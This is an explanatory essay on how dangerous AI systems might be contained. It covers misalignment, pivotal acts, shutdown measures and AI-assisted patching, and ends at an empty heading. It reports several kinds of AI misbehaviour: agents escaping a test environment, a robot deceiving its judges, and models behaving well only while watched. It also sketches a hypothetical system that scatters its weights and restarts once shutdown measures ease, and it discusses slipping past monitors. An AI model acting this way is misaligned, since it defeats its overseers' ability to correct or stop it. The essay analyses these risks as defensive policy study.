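# Stopping dangerous AI systems: why safe systems are not enough, how capability evaluations could trigger joint limits, and when force may be used

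## What counts as a dangerous AI system, and what stopping one means

A dangerous AI system is one that could cause catastrophic harm, either by pursuing aims its developers did not intend or by helping people who want to cause such harm. Several companies and governments are building very powerful systems at the same time, so one developer making its own system safe does not prevent another from releasing an unsafe one. This raises the question of whether safe systems, and the people who run them, must be able to stop dangerous ones, and if so, how and on whose authority. The question is part of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, but answering it also requires some knowledge of computer security, law and military strategy.

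The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* what a single project might do with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that whoever first built a powerful system safely would have to use it to keep others from building an unsafe one. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* that he and Luke Muehlhauser used the term "AI deployment problem" for the general question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to deploying theirs.

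In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and tools. According to The Indian Express, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not think such incidents show humans losing control, because the agents were still working on tasks people had given them and people could still intervene.

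### Models, weights, agents and copies

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very long list of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly until the outputs improve. The trained weights are a file, which someone loads onto specialised chips to use the model. The chips do the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. These chips and the data centres that house them are called compute.

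An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program for writing and running code, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. A chatbot, by contrast, answers and then waits. What an agent can affect depends on its permissions, meaning the passwords it holds, the networks it can reach and the money it can spend. An AI system consists of the model, its tools, its permissions and the computers they run on.

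An AI model is harder to eliminate than a nuclear reactor because it can be copied. A reactor sits in one place, where inspectors can find it, guards can block access and engineers can dismantle it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive small enough for a coat pocket, and the copy works as well as the original. Nobody can tell from one copy how many others exist, and destroying the data centre where a model runs doesn't affect a backup in another country.

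Whoever holds the weights and enough compute can run the model, whether or not the developer agrees. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, therefore advises governments to strengthen the security around weights. A copy on a drive does nothing until someone runs it, and running a very large model takes many chips and a steady supply of electricity. A running copy is therefore much harder to hide than a stored one.

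### Misaligned aims and harmful users

A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. Training reinforces outputs that look right rather than setting a model's aims directly, so the resulting aims may match the developers' intentions in every test but differ from them later. For example, a company might train a system to keep a network secure and end up with one that treats the staff who could switch it off as a threat to the network.

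Better alignment does not protect against harmful users. A perfectly aligned system does what its user intends, so a user who intends to make a biological weapon gets competent help. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), which lists ways that work on alignment can backfire, calls this the "bad principal problem" (a principal is the person on whose behalf another acts). It also describes a "dangerous valley," where a modest improvement in alignment can make a system safe enough that its developer gains by deploying it, while society would still be better off without it. A system can therefore be dangerous even if its developer honestly believes it is safe enough to sell.

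Whether the operator of a dangerous system will help stop it depends on the source of the danger. A company running a misaligned system is likely to be among the victims, so it has good reason to help once it believes the warning, while a group using an obedient system to do harm will resist.

Some dangers come from neither misuse nor misalignment. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on AI risk commonly list structural risks alongside these two. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes cases of roughly this kind as "accidental" loss of control. Many AI systems, none with a hostile aim, react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash. There is no single system at fault to switch off. He proposes a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off like the rule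 that halts American share trading in a steep fall. It separates the systems, and people investigate before reconnecting them.

*The Problem*, an essay that calls for an aggressive policy response, attributes the lethal danger to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with the wrong goals. Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose control to AI well below that level, and have long been able to. The two claims are compatible because Chin and colleagues define control very broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they count losses of every size. Most of these losses fall far short of a catastrophe, so their finding that loss of control is already possible is not a reason for the drastic measures that only a catastrophe could justify.

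### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a system is able to do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network when asked. Other evidence is needed to judge the system's inclination, meaning what it tends to do, including whether it would ever break into a network unasked. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which specified precautions or limits are required.

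*Safety Cases* (2024) applies to AI a method already used in six British industries, in which a developer must give a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. One such argument, called inability, is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Another, called trustworthiness, is that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not.

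Once someone copies the weights, some of these safety arguments hold up much better than others. The copy keeps the model's capabilities. It also keeps any trained-in reluctance to cause harm, but the new holder can train that away at a small fraction of the original training cost. The copy does not include the safeguards around the model (monitoring, restricted network access, the off switch). A system that is safe because it is trustworthy, or because its developer watches it closely, may therefore be safe only in that developer's hands. The argument that a system is unable to cause harm holds up better, though further training and better tools can weaken it too.

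A rogue AI is a system acting outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher cited by The Indian Express, objects that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" assume intentions that the behaviour may not establish. He has a point about how people use the word, but this definition depends only on who controls the system, so a system can be rogue because of a bug.

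### From withdrawn permissions to destroyed hardware

The measures for stopping an AI system begin with steps an engineer can reverse in a minute and end with steps nobody can reverse.

1. Withdraw permissions. The operator cancels the agent's passwords, network access or spending rights. The model keeps running and producing outputs, but they no longer reach anything that matters.
2. End the run. The operator shuts down the running processes. The weights stay in storage, and anyone with access can start the system again.
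3. Delete copies. The operator, or someone who has broken in, erases the weights. This is final only if it reaches every copy, backups included.
4. Cut off compute. A cloud provider closes the account, a government orders a data centre to shut down, or a utility cuts the power. This can disable copies that nobody has located, provided they depend on machines the authorities can reach. It also takes down whatever else was running on those machines.
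5. Destroy the hardware. Chips take a long time to replace, so the effect lasts. People may die, and stored copies elsewhere survive.

More severe ways of stopping an AI system are not necessarily more effective. Erasing the last copy of a model stops it permanently without physical damage, while bombing a data centre delays the system by only some months if the owner kept a backup abroad.

Gruetzemacher sorts measures for stopping a dangerous AI system by how much other infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures stay within one data centre and consist of closer monitoring, isolating the system, or using another AI against it. Class 1 measures shut down whole computing clusters or cloud regions, divide or disconnect networks, and disable autonomous robots. Class 2 measures turn off electricity and industrial production. He expects these to harm billions of people through lost medical care,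 food and water, and would use them only if humanity were about to be completely disempowered. The scheme is conceptual, and he describes the lines between the classes as grey. He also sets aside the problems of detecting an incident and verifying what it is. This is a large omission in practice, because officials who cannot tell a Class 0 incident from a Class 2 incident do not know which measures to use.

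Disempowering a system means taking away its money, machines and helpers, human or artificial, without necessarily deleting it. (Writers on AI risk more often use the word for humans losing power to AI.) A disempowered system may still run, but it cannot pay for servers, reach a network or get anyone to act for it. Gruetzemacher sets the same standard for the emergency phase of a response, in which a system may survive so long as it can no longer operate freely. Disempowerment has the advantage of not requiring officials to find every copy, but it lasts only as long as the restrictions do. If officials lift them while a working copy remains, Gruetzemacher argues, the danger returns at close to its former size, so they must either eliminate the system first or keep the restrictions in place indefinitely.

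Any of these measures can involve force, which in the broad sense means a coercive act against an AI system or its hardware without the operator's consent. An outsider who hacks in to cancel an agent's passwords is using force, even though that is the mildest measure available, while a company that wipes its own weights is not. In international law, "use of force" has a narrower meaning and concerns how states act towards one another.

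### An unfinished project, a running system, a system that has spread

Containment is the general term for stopping others from deploying a dangerous system, or stopping a deployed one from causing a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher uses it more narrowly, to mean stopping an incident already under way. The broad meaning covers three quite different targets, and people arguing about stopping AI often switch between them without saying so.

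Outsiders who want to stop an AI project before its system is finished can act on its people, chips, electricity and money, through laws, export controls, bargaining or, at the extreme, sabotage. At that stage there are at most some half-trained weights, and no agent whose permissions anyone could withdraw. Outsiders also have to rely on a forecast, because the finished system might have turned out harmless, or the project might have failed by itself.

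A system running under its developer's control is technically the easiest to stop. The developer has the passwords and the off switch and knows where the copies are, so it can withdraw permissions, end the run and delete the weights within hours. The difficulty is getting the developer to agree. If it refuses, outsiders have to persuade it, compel it by law or overcome its defences, and a government may be helping to defend it.

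A system has spread when copies exist beyond the developer's reach, because it copied itself or because someone stole or published the weights, and no single switch can then stop it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, uses "loss of control" for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher calls for a response plan where control can still be regained. Where it can't, he says the loss has to be prevented by making infrastructure harder to seize, since nothing can be done afterwards.

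In his view, how hard it is to stop a system that has spread depends on how capable and how entrenched it is. A very capable system that has only just escaped still relies on machines that investigators can identify and, for a short time, cut off. A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices can be very hard to eradicate because it is so widespread, even if each agent is unimpressive. The worst case is a system that is both capable and entrenched. He imagines such a system splitting its weights among thousands of consumer devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the emergency measures are easing, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. This is a thought experiment, and he concedes that a model scattered in this way would run with severe delays, but it shows why a successful shutdown is weak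 evidence that a system that has spread is gone.

Responders may not know which target they face. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as key to shaping the international response. An attack that seems to come from a system that has spread may come from one that somebody is still running on purpose. In that case, confronting the operator may be the quickest way to end the attack, while shutting down networks across half the world would do enormous damage and leave the operator free to start again.

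## Why one developer's safe system does not protect against another's unsafe one

*Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) explains why a careful developer can't count on the spread of safe AI systems to make dangerous ones harmless. A nearcast works through strategic questions on the assumption that very powerful AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. If the spread of safe systems did make dangerous ones harmless, nobody would need to withdraw permissions or cut off compute.

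1. Several companies or governments will be able to build very powerful AI at about the same time.
2. Such a system may be misaligned, and its developer may be unable to tell. Training that punishes bad behaviour can teach a system to behave well only while people are in a position to stop it.
3. The system will promise so much money and power that some developers will deploy it anyway, because they don't believe in the danger or because they fear that a rival will go first.
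4. One dangerous system could be enough to cause a global catastrophe, even if all the others are safe.
5. A safe system does not prevent this merely by being safe. Yudkowsky has remarked that if all you want is an object that does nothing dangerous, a sponge will do.

The conclusion is that cautious actors, the developers and governments who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, must together be able to contain the incautious ones. This depends mostly on the claim that a single dangerous system could be enough to cause a catastrophe, which is also the claim with the best arguments against it.

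A developer close to building an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe faces two dangers. Action risk is the chance that its own system turns out misaligned and causes one. Inaction risk is the chance that it holds back and a less careful rival's system causes one instead. Karnofsky takes both seriously, so he rejects both building as fast as possible and leaving the field. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the runners. In theory the developer should deploy when holding back is riskier than going ahead, but to compare the risks it has to guess how safe its own system is, how close its rivals are to building theirs, and how careless they are. Every developer also has a motive to decide that its own system is the safe one.

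Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, some developers might still build the dangerous one. Karnofsky finds this scenario nerve-wracking because so many different developers would have to make the extra effort. If, for illustration, each of ten developers independently had a 90% chance of making it, there would be about a 35% chance that all ten did. Developers who skip it won't necessarily lose customers. A company can train out the bad behaviour that customers notice, and a system that would misbehave only once nobody could stop it would sell just as well as a safe one.

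### Magma, IAIA and the three phases

To work out what a careful developer should do, Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma and an organisation called IAIA (International AI Agency). Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI that could do essentially all the work of advancing science and technology. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. IAIA tracks such projects and acts to censure or shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit that can monitor only the companies that let it in to an agency backed by a treaty. Its main asset is that governments trust its advice. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are both competent and well-meaning and see each other that way, which he admits is fairly rosy.

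In phase 1, nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works on alignment, protects its weights from theft, explores deals with rivals to ease the race, and produces evidence about how real the danger is and which safety methods work. IAIA monitors companies, pushes them to improve security, and passes the evidence on. Both have to be selective about sharing findings, since one that helps make AI safe may also help make it powerful. Karnofsky would sometimes share such findings only with cautious companies, but he leaves open how to identify them.

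Phase 2 begins when Magma has built safe AI systems, but the danger from everyone else is as large as before. Magma must therefore use its systems to strengthen the world's defences, find cheaper ways to align AI that it can offer to others, and help IAIA track and counter dangerous projects. It must also keep improving its systems so that they stay ahead of less safe ones. If this looks insufficient, Karnofsky would have IAIA urge governments to take drastic measures.

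Phase 3 is the period after the risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI has become very low. The main remaining danger is that people will misuse systems that follow instructions, including to seize power.

The weak spot in this plan is Magma's lead. Competitors can't see Magma's motives, so they can't tell whether it is advancing its capabilities to protect the world or to win. They may speed up in response, which makes phase 2 shorter and more dangerous. IAIA could reassure them, but only if they trust it.

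### Ten developers

One developer's safety may do little to protect everyone else, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that ten developers are each building a powerful system, and that each independently has a 2% chance of releasing one that causes a catastrophe. The probability that all ten avoid it is 0.98^10, or 81.7%, so the chance of at least one catastrophic release is 18.3%.

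| What changes | Chance of at least one catastrophic release |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 16.6% |
| All ten developers halve their own risk | 9.6% |
| Someone stops nine in ten dangerous releases | 2.0% |

Making one company perfectly safe barely reduces the total risk. Nine of the ten companies would have to become perfectly safe to bring the total down to 2%. A modest improvement adopted by every company reduces the risk far more than perfect safety at one, which is a good reason for Magma to give its safety methods away. Efforts to stop dangerous releases also have to continue over time. If each company's 2% risk is yearly, the overall chance over five years is about 64%, or about 10% if someone stops nine in ten dangerous releases throughout that period.

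The 18.3% figure assumes that the ten systems fail independently, but developers copy one another's methods, so a flaw in a popular training technique could appear in all ten at once. If the systems all fail together or not at all, the chance of a catastrophe is only 2%, but when one happens, the systems that were expected to help have the same flaw. Developers also affect one another's odds of failure. Publishing a good safety method lowers those odds, while announcing an impressive result may frighten other developers into cutting corners. If a developer's weights are stolen, the thief becomes in effect an eleventh developer.

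Assuming that all developers pose equal risks is just as unrealistic. Suppose instead that nine careful developers each pose a 0.5% risk and one careless developer poses a 14.5% risk. The total risk is again 18.3%. Making one of the careful developers perfectly safe lowers the total only to 17.9%, while making the careless one perfectly safe lowers it to 4.4%. The companies that most want to adopt a new safety method are probably the careful ones, where it reduces the total risk least.

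Finally, the calculation assumes that the safe developer's system does nothing to reduce the risks from the other nine. People who accept the argument so far disagree about what that developer, or anyone else, should do about those risks.

### One decisive act

Yudkowsky wants the first safe system to perform what he calls a pivotal act, one so far-reaching that nobody can build an unsafe system afterwards. His toy example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. People who take the idea seriously generally want the AI to carry out one narrow, specified task rather than decide what is best for the future, because a system that only has to do that task doesn't need to share human values in full. If the act worked, it would reduce the risk from the other nine developers to zero but add whatever risk the act itself carries.

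In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that powerful AI could cause human extinction, and that some project probably will cause it if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one. But he does not think the first group should therefore attack everyone else's hardware. He thinks much of the damage from such a plan would come years before the attack. A company planning an attack has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions stop cooperating with it, and its own staff begin to distrust colleagues who voice doubts. Rivals learn of the plan from former employees, so they race harder and fear for their physical safety. If the company obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can intervene. The attack itself means sending an AI that may be deceiving its makers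 to invade other people's property.

Critch also finds a gap in the reasoning, because a company with very powerful AI doesn't have to use it directly to shut down the others. Well before that point, the company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware to deal with runaway AI, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

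I think a reader's comment under the essay identifies the main disagreement between the two camps, which is that people who favour pivotal acts mostly expect institutions not to listen. Telling someone that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. This disagreement is about how governments respond to evidence, so experience can settle it, unlike a disagreement about ethics.

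It is also unclear whether the act is feasible. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the first reliably obedient systems won't be able to build tiny robots that melt chips if AI improves gradually. They would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch the world for new ones. This could fail or escalate into nuclear war. But the essay is no more optimistic about holding back, because obedient systems would spread to more and more owners, any of whom could order a system to hide, improve itself and take over. The result resembles a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each owner does better by attacking, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody attacked. The worst people may well strike first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

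One commenter noticed a tension here. If whoever attacks first wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because it is a first attack. If it isn't feasible, a first attacker can't keep new rivals from appearing either. The essay's author replied that an act can be possible but still dangerous and bloody, so ruthless people would go ahead while scrupulous people delayed. This reply supports the concern about who strikes first, but it also weakens the case against early action. In a later addition, the essay concludes that the first groups to control such AI will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky.

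### Regulation first, or many partial measures

Otto Barten, a campaigner on existential risk, starts from the same premises and observes that the leading companies do not seem to be planning a pivotal act. Without one, an aligned system might cure diseases and make everyone richer, but somebody else could still build an unaligned one later. He therefore thinks rules limiting access to the necessary hardware or data would reduce the risk of extinction more than further alignment research. He would let companies build AI if they can show that it is safe and beneficial.

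Critics worry that enforcing such rules everywhere and indefinitely may require a great deal of surveillance, because better chips and training methods will reduce the resources needed to build a dangerous system. A government with those powers could use them against dissidents. Barten is more optimistic that democracies can restrict some industries and stay free. He adds that much the same rules would be needed even after someone aligned a powerful AI, because others could still run such systems without the safety measures.

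The ten-developer example supports Barten to the extent that regulation applies to all ten developers, including the careless one. But this doesn't mean alignment research can wait. A regulator who can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one has to ban both or rely on the developer's claim that its system is safe. And if no developer knows how to build a safe system, the rules amount to a permanent ban, which gives far more people a reason to evade the rules.

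Karnofsky favours several measures that each help a little if they go slightly well and a lot if they go very well, rather than one decisive step. His measures are alignment research, standards backed by monitoring, better security for model weights, and a careful company near the front of the field. To use invented numbers again, suppose that better methods halve each developer's 2% risk, monitoring catches half of the dangerous systems that remain, and stronger defences defeat half of those that get through. Each developer's risk falls to 0.25% and the total to about 2.5%. Together, the three measures reduce the risk nearly as much as a single measure that stops nine releases in ten.

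This works only if the measures fail independently, which is doubtful. A developer that ignores safety research is also likely to avoid monitors, and a system that can deceive the monitors may also be able to get past the defences. Voluntary standards could even slow cautious companies while others overtake them. Karnofsky acknowledges that risk, but expects reckless companies to have trouble attracting talented staff and customers. Partial measures are still the easiest of these answers to start on, because a developer can secure its model weights without waiting for a treaty or a superintelligence.

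### Could humanity survive one unaligned superintelligence?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, denies that one dangerous system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. He gives the example of North Korea, which is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs. It might rule the world if someone could move it two hundred years into the past, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak agrees that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed, but argues that one among many would face opponents of similar ability.

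He treats intelligence, roughly, as a quantity of compute that people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. Order survives today because societies devote much more to keeping the peace than criminals, terrorists and rogue states devote to breaking it. AI makes both sides more effective, so he expects order to survive as long as the defenders keep a sufficient lead. He adds that the difficulty of an attack may rise faster than its scale, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. If aligned systems are stronger than unaligned ones, they should also discover dangerous new technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

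This is a serious objection to the ten-developer calculation, which counts every dangerous release as a catastrophe. If defenders can withstand most of these releases, the figure of 18.3% is far too high. But North Korea is weak evidence that containment is unnecessary, because other states hold it in check with sanctions and the threat of retaliation. It also can't copy itself, and threats work on its leaders because they want to survive. An AI system might be able to copy itself and might not be deterred by threats to its survival.

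Barak says that an unaligned superintelligence could do massive harm. His conclusion that safe systems can protect people holds only if aligned systems outmatch unaligned ones and people make sure that the aligned systems are working for the defence. He wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to safety research, monitoring and other protective work, which is close to Karnofsky's phase 2. Barak and Karnofsky differ on how many releases the world could survive, which depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

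### When safer systems add to the danger

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes how a safer system could even make matters worse. An aligned system is more useful, so it earns more money, which the developer can spend on training a more powerful successor. Talk of danger can also attract people to the technology. Worries about large-scale AI risk played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper doesn't treat every such effect as large, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable that an accidental contribution from safety research may hardly matter.

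Safety work can also reassure people too much. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made the human judges think it had succeeded. A developer that makes the same mistake about a powerful system may release it believing it is safe. Even a method that works well on current systems can do harm if governments take its success as evidence that future systems will be safe too.

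The dangerous valley, where a release is worthwhile for the developer but not for society, exists because a catastrophe costs the developer much less than it costs everyone. Suppose a release brings the developer $10 billion and everyone else $30 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion, all it has, and the world $10 trillion. At a 20% risk, the developer expects to lose $20 billion, so it doesn't release the system. Safety researchers then reduce the risk to 2%. The developer's expected loss falls to $2 billion and it goes ahead, although the world's expected loss is $200 billion against a total gain of $40 billion. The release becomes worthwhile for the world only if the risk falls much further, to 0.1% for example. In the ten-developer example, this company added nothing to the total risk while its system was too dangerous to release, but adds 2% after the improvement.

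Licensing addresses this directly, because a regulator can refuse a release that the developer would profit from. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* also recommends outside audits and advises developers to keep the ability to withdraw a system if they misjudged it, which means not publishing the weights.

None of this helps when the developer itself is malicious. Better alignment even removes one reason for such a developer to hold back, the fear that the system might turn on its owner. A malicious group can also use a model that someone else has aligned instead of doing that work itself. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers with access to a language model's weights removed most of its safety training on consumer-grade computers for a few hundred dollars. The paper still judges alignment work very beneficial overall, provided that people deal with these problems.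 Dealing with malicious developers means keeping them from getting large computing clusters and other companies' weights, which no developer can do by making its own system safer.

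## What safe AI systems can do against unsafe ones

People can use safe systems to defend against unsafe ones, so the ten-developer calculation was too pessimistic in assuming that a safe system does nothing about the risk from the other nine developers. Safe systems can repair software before anyone attacks it, watch networks for intruders, help investigators, compete with unsafe systems for money and allies, and help governments find dangerous projects. Most of the measured evidence concerns software repair, so the case for the other uses rests mainly on argument.

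### Repairing software flaws

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. An unsafe AI system could use vulnerabilities to break into other people's computers and copy itself there. One such mistake is copying an incoming message into memory without checking its length. A message that is too long then spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can plant instructions for the computer to carry out. The repair, known as a patch, may be a single line of code that checks the length.

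To repair a software flaw, a safe system reads the program's code, picks out a suspicious passage and writes an input that triggers the flaw, proving that it is real. It then writes a patch and checks that the input no longer triggers the flaw and that the program still does its job. The system needs access to the code and somebody with the authority to accept the patch and send it to users.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition to automate finding and patching software flaws. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average patch took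 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six flaws they found in C, the language most operating systems are written in. These totals combine the work of seven teams, so any one system probably found and patched fewer flaws.

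In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began a much larger effort, in which about 50 organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

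Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. A post on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) records early results from the company's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives later ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
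| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Even these reports cover only a small part of what the models found. By November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some of the unpatched flaws may be false alarms. But the main reason for the delay is a shortage of volunteers, who have to read each report, decide whether it matters and design a repair that breaks nothing else. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

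Companies repairing their own code move faster. Anthropic's customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI says human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its code-scanning tool as fixed. Both figures come from companies that sell the tools, and neither shows how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

The security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses the second complaint. It includes a hash for each finding, which is a code computed from the details. When Anthropic eventually publishes the details, outsiders can use the hash to check that they haven't been altered. The hashes can't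 show whether another model would have found the same flaws.

The number of patches doesn't show whether software has become harder to break into. The best sign that it has comes from Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that awards prizes for hacking popular software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The timing suggests that several contestants had built their attacks on the same flaw, in which case one patch blocked all of those attacks.

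### The balance between attack and defence

An attacker needs only one flaw to get in, so a defender's first repairs make little difference, and most of the benefit comes when hardly any flaws remain. As an invented example, suppose a company's software contains 100 usable flaws and an attacker's AI has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. That chance is still 92% after the company repairs 50 flaws, but it falls to 40% after 90 repairs and to 5% after 99.

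Defenders have advantages that this calculation leaves out. One patch can protect every user of a program, and a developer can search its code for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it. Similar AI systems also tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches with a good model removes the ones an attacker was most likely to find. But this also means that once defenders find a flaw, someone else may soon find it too.

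A pair of flaws known as PHP2Shell illustrates both effects. They had gone unnoticed for over ten years in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to the newsletter *Examine Your Assumptions*, researchers at the security firm Calif found them in August 2026, using an OpenAI model they had received through a programme for defenders. A second team found them independently within days, using a Google model. The defenders' lead of about two months was not quite long enough. The patch came out on 21 October, but The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that a cloud provider had already detected an attempted attack on 17 October.

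Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. This used to be slow, skilled work. In November 2026, Google reported finding a system it called exploit_agent that did all of this without human direction, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The system compared versions of popular website software around the clock, wrote an attack for each flaw, and launched it at sites still running the old version.

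Users install patches slowly. In an annual survey of data breaches cited by The Costa Rica News, the median time organisations took to finish installing a patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Attackers took about seven days to start using a newly published flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2018. On these figures, a typical organisation would be exposed for about five weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* cites a tracker that put the attackers' average at one day in 2026 and projects one minute for 2027. The projection is an extrapolation, and the averages cover only flaws that attackers used. However, PHP2Shell attacks were reported 19 minutes after the flaws became public.

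Attackers are also using more flaws for which no patch exists yet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are found and exploited. According to *Examine Your Assumptions*, the group counted an average of eight attacks a month using flaws that had no patch in 2025 and eleven a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Better detection could explain part of the rise.

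In the long run, AI may well favour defenders, since a program has a limited number of flaws and its developer can search for them first. The years before that are more dangerous, because AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. People also keep using insecure methods long after learning of their weaknesses. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

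OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak that gives defenders strong models before anyone else, in an attempt to get through this period safely. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders have only a short time to prepare before attackers use such models at scale. The company has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for recipients such as local governments, community banks and operators of essential services. This helps because a small water company can't afford the security team that a large bank has. But the time gained is useful only if the recipients can install patches faster than they do now.

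### Watching networks and helping investigators

A safe system may still catch an intruder who exploits a remaining flaw. A monitoring system learns what normal activity on a network looks like and raises an alarm when it detects something unusual, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of files at night. It needs complete records and somebody ready to act on the alarm.

Barak considers detection more important than training AI systems to refuse harmful requests. An attacker has to get around refusals only once but has to avoid detection every time, which favours the defender when an attack has many steps. If an attack takes 50 steps and a monitor has an independent 5% chance of noticing each one, it catches the attack 92% of the time. But an attacker who has worked out what the monitor overlooks may get past it at every step. False alarms are also a problem. On a network that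 records a million harmless events a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand raises a thousand false alarms daily.

Even quick detection may not help if the response is slow. In September 2026, AI agents broke into a Dutch institute that handles reports of software flaws, then worked without human direction. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. A defending AI system with the institute's advance permission could have begun disconnecting the affected machines within minutes.

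After an attack, an AI system can help investigators by reading logs, reconstructing the intruder's steps and comparing the code with code from earlier attacks. It can also help while a crime is in progress. Anthropic says Mythos helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But investigators depend on the evidence available. Google learned about exploit_agent because somebody had left the server it ran on open to the internet. Records there suggested a particular interest in French media and education websites, but Google has not said who ran it. A more careful operator would have left less evidence, and a very capable AI system might plant evidence that incriminates someone else.

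### Competing for money and allies

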